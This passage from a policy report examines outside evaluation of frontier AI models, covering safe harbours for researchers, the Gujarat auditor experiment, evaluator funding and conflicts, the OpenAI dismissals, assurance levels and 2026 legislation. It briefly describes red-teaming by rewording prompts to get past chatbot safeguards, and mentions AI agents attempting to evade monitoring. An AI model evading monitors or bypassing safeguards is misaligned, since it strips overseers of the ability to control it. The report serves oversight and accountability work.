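Security concerns therefore justify carefully controlling copies of weights and what reviewers publish. They are a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which employees Apollo may meet, since OpenAI has already agreed to let Apollo's team see sensitive material. Internal chat is a harder case, because Slack messages may mix safety discussions with customer data and legal advice. A company could still let reviewers search the channels where its safety teams work.

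### Researchers without an invitation

All of these agreements cover organisations that the developers agreed to work with. Journalists, academics and independent researchers usually have to test the public version of a model through an ordinary account.

To test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers who say they want to hurt themselves, a researcher has to pose as such a teenager, perhaps hundreds of times, and see whether rewording a request gets past the safeguards. The company's terms of service may forbid attempts to bypass them. Its automated systems can't easily distinguish the research from misuse and may close the account. The researcher could then lose months of work and access to the chatbot being studied.

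Legal risk can discourage researchers even if no company sues. Breaking a company's terms of use could lead to a breach-of-contract claim, and some laws against unauthorised computer access are vague enough to worry a university's lawyers. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover a study of biased answers or harmful advice.

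Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators. They argued that outside evaluators are independent of company interests and bring a wider range of perspectives. For example, a specialist in cyberattacks may not think to test how a chatbot answers a frightened teenager.

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers who follow certain rules. The rules might require them to avoid other people's private data, do only what is needed to demonstrate a fault, and report it before publishing. The promise should also protect researchers' access to their accounts, because they can't finish a study if they can't log in.

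The hardest part of a safe harbour is deciding who qualifies. If anyone can qualify by claiming to be a researcher, people who want instructions for a weapon will do so too, but if the company decides, it can turn away its critics. One solution is for a university or another independent body to check researchers in advance and hear appeals from those who lose their accounts. This still excludes researchers without the right connections, unless the body also accepts applications from people outside universities. A safe harbour only protects researchers who use the access they already have, and doesn't require a company to give anyone more.

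Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Software companies have long had channels for reporting security flaws, and researchers commonly give the company a fixed period to repair a flaw before publishing it. AI faults don't always fit this process, because a model may give a harmful answer only some of the time and the company may be unable to remove the fault with a single repair.

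If a model gives a harmful answer 3% of the time, a company that tries the reported prompt 20 times has about a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing no harmful answer. It would need 99 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A useful report therefore has to include the exact model version, the prompt and settings, how many attempts the researcher made and how many produced a harmful answer. Without the number of attempts, the company might conclude in good faith that the problem doesn't exist.

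The same prompt may work on models from several developers. If the researcher tells only one developer, users of the other models remain exposed. A shared reporting centre could warn every affected company and keep the prompt private while they respond. The centre would need to set a deadline, or one slow company could delay publication for everyone.

Companies have so far adopted the parts of this that leave them in control. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have offered rewards to outsiders who find certain ways around their models' safeguards. These programmes give some researchers permission to attack a model, but the company chooses which faults count and may require participants to keep their findings confidential. A researcher studying harmful advice to teenagers may find that no programme covers the work.

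The embedded assessments haven't changed the position of uninvited researchers. Transluce acknowledges that such assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight, and supports efforts to give other researchers more access. A safe harbour would be much cheaper for a company than an embedded team because it requires no office space, laptops or access to secret material. But the company would have to accept criticism from researchers it didn't choose and whose questions it hadn't approved.

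## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An evaluator may see everything it needs and still hesitate to publish bad news, because the developer it criticises can decide not to invite it back. Independence from this kind of pressure has four parts:

- who selects the reviewer
- who pays the reviewer
- who sets the questions
- what the reviewer's staff stand to gain later, such as a job with the developer or a profit on its shares

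A reviewer can be independent in one of these ways but not the others. A charity might pay for a review while the developer picks the reviewer and limits the work to one easy question. An unpaid maintainer has no fee to lose by refusing a change, but may hope to work for the company that submitted it.

There is little direct evidence of how these pressures affect AI reviews. Some of the best evidence from any field comes from India, where researchers changed how factories got their pollution auditors and then measured the pollution themselves.

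### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An outside firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. The rules had safeguards on paper. For example, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

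*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered the audit reports unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

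The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories around two cities. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per audit, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
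3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were above it. Auditors had reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

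The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance less often at the factories in the new one, so the new system attracting more honest firms can't explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

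About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Factories slightly over the limit probably had little reason to clean up, even when auditors reported honestly, because the regulator rarely threatened closure or cut off their power. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

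The reduction in emissions is less certain than the improvement in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues also couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, because they introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but they hadn't randomised that step. They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300.

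### When does honesty pay?

A simple calculation helps explain why the four changes work better together. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, it loses future business worth *L*. If it hides the fault, there is a chance *p* that someone re-checks the work, in which case the evaluator pays a penalty *F*. An evaluator that cares only about money gains by telling the truth when:

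*p* × *F* > *L*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evaluator would lose $200,000 in future fees and the penalty is $500,000. The chance of a re-check must then exceed 200,000 / 500,000, or 40%. If the chance is 20%, as in Gujarat, the penalty must exceed $1 million.

This assumes that a re-check always exposes a hidden fault. If it does so only half the time, the chance of a re-check has to exceed 80%. If it does so 22% of the time, which was the AuditBench agent's success rate on the hardest models, even a guaranteed re-check isn't enough, because the expected penalty is only $110,000. A re-checker who can read the evaluator's notes should do better than one who has to find the fault from scratch.

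Random assignment lowers *L*, the other side of the inequality. If an evaluator's report doesn't affect who gets the next job, *L* is close to zero, and a small chance of a modest penalty is enough to deter a lenient report. Paying a fixed fee from a central pool also stops the client from rewarding leniency with a higher fee. But the client could still pay a bribe if nobody re-checks the reports, and an honest evaluator would lose money if the fee didn't cover the work.

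Larger penalties have limits because a small nonprofit can't pay $1 million, and evaluators may avoid difficult cases if an honest mistake could bankrupt them. Losing the right to do the work may be a more practical threat. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, that could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. This body could both do the re-check and impose the penalty.

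### How far AI evaluation resembles a factory audit

The basic conflict is the same, since an AI developer usually chooses its evaluators and can choose different ones next time. A second team could also re-check some of the work by running the same test on the same weights, or by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the first team classified as harmless.

In Gujarat, the auditors and the re-checkers measured the same pollutants with the same technology, but AI evaluators may have no such shared measurement. Two evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows deception, and penalising every disagreement would encourage each to write what they expected the other to write. Re-checks therefore suit counts and test scores better than overall judgements of risk.

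The factories also faced a legal limit and a regulator that enforced it. About 10% of those that submitted audits had their water or power cut off at least once in the year before the trial. An AI developer can usually release its model whatever the evaluator concludes, so more honest reports might not change its behaviour. The developer can also end a voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the evaluator.

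Gujarat had enough auditors for random assignment, with 42 audit firms in the first year. AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A specialist in biological weapons also can't take over a study of hacking. A Gujarat auditor needed about three days a year at each factory, while METR spent 11 weeks studying the pace of Anthropic's research. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where a reviewer needs time to learn the client's business.

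| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The factory | A lottery | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides free use of its models |
| Who sets the questions | State rules | State rules | METR, within the access it has agreed with Anthropic |
| What the reviewer may gain later | Repeat business | A bonus for accuracy | Continued access, and possible jobs for its staff |

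### Who pays evaluators now

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models. It says payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline it. A fixed fee gives assessors no direct financial reward for a favorable review. But they may still want another contract, and OpenAI can choose someone else without giving a reason.

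METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its money comes mainly from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. It also receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

This protects METR from losing fees, but a developer could still hurt it badly by withdrawing access. According to NPR, METR acknowledged in one of its reports that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with companies because it works with non-public models and uses the companies' products without paying their full cost. The incentive condition applies here too, with *L* as the value of future access.

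Philanthropy can now support much larger evaluators than it did two years ago. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Its contributions for 2024 totalled $13.6 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Donors can lose interest or favour some risks over others, and an evaluator that relies on one large donor becomes dependent on it. METR says in *Why donate?* that it relies on a wide range of donors to keep its evaluations independent.

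Staff are a large part of the cost. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that METR needs people who understand the latest safety research, so it has to compete for them with the companies it assesses.

Other evaluators think they should charge. Apollo Research, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), argues for fair payment and wants the field to model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditors, for example, earn fees from the companies they audit. Payment lets evaluators grow without waiting for donors, and it makes developers bear a cost they create. Gujarat's old system shows the risk of letting clients pay reviewers without protecting the reviewers from client pressure.

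Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. It grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Its investors will presumably expect a return. If the money comes from businesses choosing a model, those customers will want to hear about faults, but if it comes from developers, Vals AI will face the same pressure as a paid auditor.

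Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The evaluators will test Anthropic's safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait for a settled funding system, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases didn't address the potential conflict of interest. Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if a critical report damaged the relationship, though its evaluators may still do honest work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the energy company Enron as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions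 from consulting for Enron and ignored signs of fraud before the company collapsed.

### Developers' power over selection and questions

An evaluator that funds its own work still needs the developer's invitation to study a private model. The developer can benefit from this without demanding a favourable report, by inviting organisations whose methods it likes or assigning a strict evaluator to a minor question.

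A short testing period also limits what a reviewer can examine, even if the developer forbids no questions. NPR reports that SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment.

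Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse poor terms, but another may accept them, and the developer can then truthfully say that outsiders tested its model. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they agreed on minimum terms and publicly named the reviews they had turned down.

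A developer that embeds outside evaluators lets them read its secrets, so it can reasonably check their identities, criminal records and ties to competitors. But if it can also reject individuals without explanation, it could remove the team member who asks the hardest questions. A fair rule would list the permitted grounds for rejection in advance and let the evaluating organization report how many people the developer had rejected.

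### Jobs, shares and friends

Some of the people best qualified to check an AI company used to work for one. They may still own shares in it, and Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually can't sell them until a certain period has passed. If a reviewer holds $300,000 of the developer's shares and expects a harsh report to reduce their value by 10%, the reviewer would expect to lose $30,000 by writing one, even if a charity pays for the whole review.

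The prospect of a future job is harder to regulate because it can influence a review even if the company under review never makes an offer. An evaluator's employee may soften a report to keep the chance of a job there. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who move to firms they once oversaw.

Personal relationships can also bias a reviewer. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it says it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Readers can take the disclosed ties into account, but they can't tell whether a different team would have reached another conclusion.

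### Pooled funds, lotteries and cooling-off periods

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on the spending figures they used in 2025, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. One company at the top of that range would contribute more than three times what METR received in 2024.

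The fund would deal with selection and payment together. Pooling the cost has an old precedent. After a steam boiler killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded a shared inspection association, which grew into today's TÜV safety inspectors.

The plan's weak point is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to help start it, but the Forum's members are the companies under review. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes an assessor can stop paying. A legal duty to contribute and a board without a company majority would help. The fund also couldn't make a developer grant access. The companies' lawyers would have to check whether competitors may lawfully cooperate this way.

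Random assignment could work on a small scale. The fund might keep a list of qualified evaluators for each subject and pick one at random for each review. Even with only three names on the list, a lenient report wouldn't improve an evaluator's odds of getting the next job. Each assignment could last two or three years, so the evaluator has time to learn the company's systems. The list would need protection from developers, who might lobby to remove a strict evaluator.

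Re-checks seem affordable. If every study took about two and a half full-time people, as METR's at Anthropic did, repeating one in five would add an average of half a full-time person per study. Finding a second team that has the skills and is allowed to see the same material would be harder. Re-checking a random sample of a report's claims would take fewer people and expose less confidential information than repeating the whole study.

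Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Disclosure takes little effort and can start immediately, but it doesn't remove the incentive. Standard terms would do more for an evaluator such as SecureBio, because a company would find it harder to offer four days if every qualified evaluator's contract required 20.

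They also call for cooling-off periods before a former AI company employee can audit the industry and before an auditor can join an AI company. The objection is that few people have the necessary skills. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that experts will probably have dealt with the companies during their careers. If only ten people could judge a particular claim and six had worked for a developer in the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period would leave four.

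A long wait before taking a company job would also make evaluation less attractive to people who could earn more elsewhere. A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. It could bar people from reviewing their former employer, anything they helped build, or any company whose shares they still hold. It could also require them to sell those shares when they can. The longest waits could apply to those who lead a review or approve its conclusions.

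Another proposal, from the policy nonprofit Fathom, is for governments to license evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large companies for revenue and start approving whatever they see. A licence can set a minimum standard, but Gujarat certified its auditors too, and they still filed false reports while the factories chose and paid them.

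### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said the company had linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators.

OpenAI said it fired all three researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and it denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than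 once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post by Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He said that the company told him this only verbally and without details, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

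Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied doing. The researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

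Wang gave a different account, in which OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. She also thought the company's explanations didn't make sense, and warned that other employees who worked closely with outsiders could be next.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and accused them of mishandling information. OpenAI said the problem went *beyond* work with an evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of it. The public record in early October didn't show what information was involved, whether sharing it broke a rule, or whether the stated reasons were a pretext. METR declined to comment. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons for saying little.

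The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI said in its October 9 statement that it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The dismissals affect other employees whichever account is true. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees can't tell from OpenAI's statement which conversations with an evaluator are safe, so a cautious person will say less. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz calls clear and good rules on this a key early test of the company. Such rules could specify what material staff may share without asking, who approves the rest, and how quickly that person must answer. OpenAI could publish them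 without revealing anything about the three cases.

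## Who must act on a review

Even when an evaluator has good access and no conflict of interest, and employees talk to it freely, the developer can still release the model as planned. A review has an effect if a different finding would have led to a different decision. A review that ends in approval therefore has an effect if a bad result would have stopped the release. A review that uncovers a serious fault has no effect if the developer would have done the same thing without it.

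### From evidence to action

For a serious fault to change a decision, the reviewer has to reach the evidence, find the fault and report it, and then someone has to act. Suppose the chances of these steps are 60%, 70%, 90% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that all four happen is:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

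The review would therefore change the decision in about 11% of cases where a serious fault exists. Perfect detection would raise this to only 16%. Raising the chance of action to 90%, with the same imperfect tests, would bring it to 34%.

A review can fail at finding faults or at acting on them, and the weaker step differs from case to case. An open-source maintainer who finds a serious fault in a change will almost always act on it, because the maintainer also decides whether to merge the change. Better tests or more time would help the maintainer most. An evaluator of a private model may be much better at finding faults but have no power to act on them.

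The chances also affect each other. A developer that knows a bad report could stop its release has a reason to show the reviewer less. If the chance of action rose to 90% but the chance of reaching the evidence fell from 60% to 30%, the combined chance would be 17%. The change would still help unless the chance of reaching the evidence fell to 20% or less. A law that gives reviews consequences therefore also needs to guarantee access.

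### Who can stop what, and when

| Who | What they can stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| Project maintainers | A change, or the next release of the project | Before the merge; afterwards they can reverse it but can't recall copies |
| Foundation | Use of the project's name, or a maintainer's control of the main copy | Usually after a dispute or a security failure |
| Company board | Training, release or internal use of a model | At any time, if someone tells the board |
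| Purchaser | Its own use of the product | Before signing or at renewal |
| Insurer | Its cover for some kinds of loss | When it writes or renews a policy |
| Regulator | Whatever its law allows | Before or after release, depending on the law |
| Court | Conduct it finds unlawful | Usually after harm or a formal complaint |

Of these, only a board, a regulator or a court can stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Customers can't, because the company isn't selling them the model. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about market pressure, using the example of Safe Superintelligence, a developer that does not prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing its systems.

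Insurers could require an audit before covering a company, or charge unaudited companies more. Some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell policies specifically for it. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the risks of deploying and using AI systems. An insurer can learn from claims how often an AI customer-service agent issues wrong refunds. It has no claims history for a model that helps someone build a weapon, so it would struggle to set prices that reward safer developers.

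Governments can also act as purchasers. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public contracts, with stricter requirements for health and defence. Governments can do this without new powers to ban models, but it only influences developers that want the contracts.

### What companies have promised

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a document that explains how the company will identify and control severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

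G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% on external audit for promising annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic, which promised a review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", scored 75%. An auditor could confirm that Anthropic had written a required report without judging whether the report's conclusion was right. OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks of its security and stress tests of its safeguards, but had not promised an audit of whether it followed its framework. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%.

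All 12 companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Even the companies that promised an outside review had promised nothing about the third step in the chain above.

A few companies did somewhat better on board oversight. OpenAI's framework lets a board committee demand information from managers and lets the board reverse managers' decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives its board or risk committee the final decision. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion.

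These scores measure written commitments, which a company may ignore or exceed in practice. Companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. By August, its framework said only that the company "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. In early 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, although Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change at length. Some of the passages behind Anthropic's scores seem to predate that revision, so its scores may be out of date.

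The biggest change since the scoring has come through contracts. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with evaluators that address the problem on which every framework scored zero, but these agreements cover only particular evaluators and can expire. A commitment in a company's framework would also apply to future evaluators, and in some places a company that broke it could face a fine.

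### Four levels of assurance

"An outside organisation audited the company" could mean three weeks of sending a model questions or several years of inspecting everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit's conclusion:

| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor still assumes | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system and some internal information | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
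| 2, moderate | At least several months; internal records, samples of training logs and staff interviews | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; weights, training data and any decision or process | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

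The first two levels mainly catch mistakes. At level 2, an auditor repeats some of the company's tests, which can reveal that the company reported only its best results. A company that hid an entire training run would probably still go undetected. Level 3 should catch most concealment, and level 4 is designed to convince even a rival government that suspects cheating.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced. Levels 3 and 4 needed further research, and they guessed that level 4 might be ready in late 2027 with enough investment.

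SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, less than is typical even for level 1. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which included staff interviews and internal data, came closer to level 2 but covered only the pace of research. The cost figures are very uncertain, but a $1 million audit would be 0.02% of revenue for a developer that brings in $5 billion a year.

Higher levels give the reviewer more access and a better chance of detecting problems. They don't oblige anyone to act on a review, but they could help people who already have the power to act. For example, a hospital could refuse any model without a recent level 2 audit, a condition that is much easier to check than a promise of "rigorous external testing". Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Refusing access would then hurt the company's result, whereas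 today it may just shorten the report.

### The law in December 2026

Laws on outside review differ in whether the reviewer checks compliance or adequacy. In a compliance audit, the reviewer checks whether the company followed its own rules, so a company with weak rules could pass every year. In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether those rules and the company's safeguards are good enough.

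| Measure | Who reviews | What the developer must show | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators the developer appoints, with exceptions | Evidence that it has assessed severe risks and keeps them acceptable | The Commission can investigate under the AI Act |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Compliance with the Act, and the extent of severe risks | Restriction, recall or fines |
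| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the Act and working internal controls | The state can seek fines for violations |
| California SB 813 (proposed) | Private bodies the state approves | That it meets the body's standards | No certificate, and so no added legal protection |
| California AB 1405 (proposed) | Auditors on a state register | Nothing new, since the bill concerns auditors | No new consequence for the developer |
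| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory outside auditor | A published safety framework and incident reports | Fines for breaking the Act |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A compliance auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed assessor | Compliance and, for the largest, adequate control of catastrophic risk | Fines for violations; suspension only if catastrophe is imminent |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Adequate internal controls | No legal penalty under the accord |

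#### The European Union

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for developers to show they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, the Act's term for the most severe, large-scale dangers.

The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for an evaluator and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

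The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from blocking every release. But evaluators may turn down a job because the developer offers too little time or insists on approving the report. The developer could then truthfully say that it had failed to find an evaluator, and the Commission might not learn why unless it looked at the terms the developer had offered.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without waiting for the developer's evaluators. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask for the restrictions or recall described earlier. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover every step from gathering evidence to enforcing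 action, but the Commission decides whether to use them.

#### The states

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

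According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its published framework and the Act's other rules, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. A developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and the maximum rises to $3 million after that.

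An audit report doesn't itself stop a developer from deploying a model. If the report showed that the developer had skipped a test its framework requires, the attorney general would have good evidence for a penalty. But the developer could pass the audit without running the test if its framework never required it. Developers might therefore make fewer specific commitments, since an auditor could find that they had broken them.

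Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. California's existing law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as breaking it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

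SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed letting developers volunteer for certification by a state-approved private body in exchange for some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection could attract companies that would resist a compulsory audit, but if the body's standards were too low, injured people would find it harder to win compensation. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It would have made auditors more accountable without requiring anyone to hire one.

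#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further than Illinois has. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on July 23, 2026, and referred to two committees.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that grow with a developer's size. A large developer would need an annual compliance audit. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

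The bill's text, U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets a timetable for each assessment:

1. The assessor examines unredacted records and systems and talks to staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the government and the developer at the same moment.
2. Within 14 days, the developer explains in writing what it will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
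4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The first step prevents a developer from withholding an unfavorable report while it argues over the wording. The government could also review redactions that officials consider too broad.

If the assessor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million a day.

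Most bad findings would fall short of this. Suppose the assessor reports that a company's monitoring misses a third of its agents' attempts to evade it, but that no catastrophe is near. The company must respond in writing, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day if it refused access or missed the deadline. But the bill lists no penalty for inadequate monitoring, or for a response the assessor considers too weak. The company could promise a small improvement and keep the model in use, while publishing a report in which the assessor calls that improvement insufficient.

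The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on outside audits of catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists the Illinois law among the bill's targets, so the Illinois audits might never begin if Congress passed the bill soon. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

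#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no law requires a company to carry out its auditor's recommendations.

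The accord may still have influenced behaviour. ITPro quotes OpenAI's statement that its new agreements with evaluators support its commitments under the accord. But Altman had already promised embedded evaluators two weeks before the signing, so OpenAI might have made the agreements anyway.

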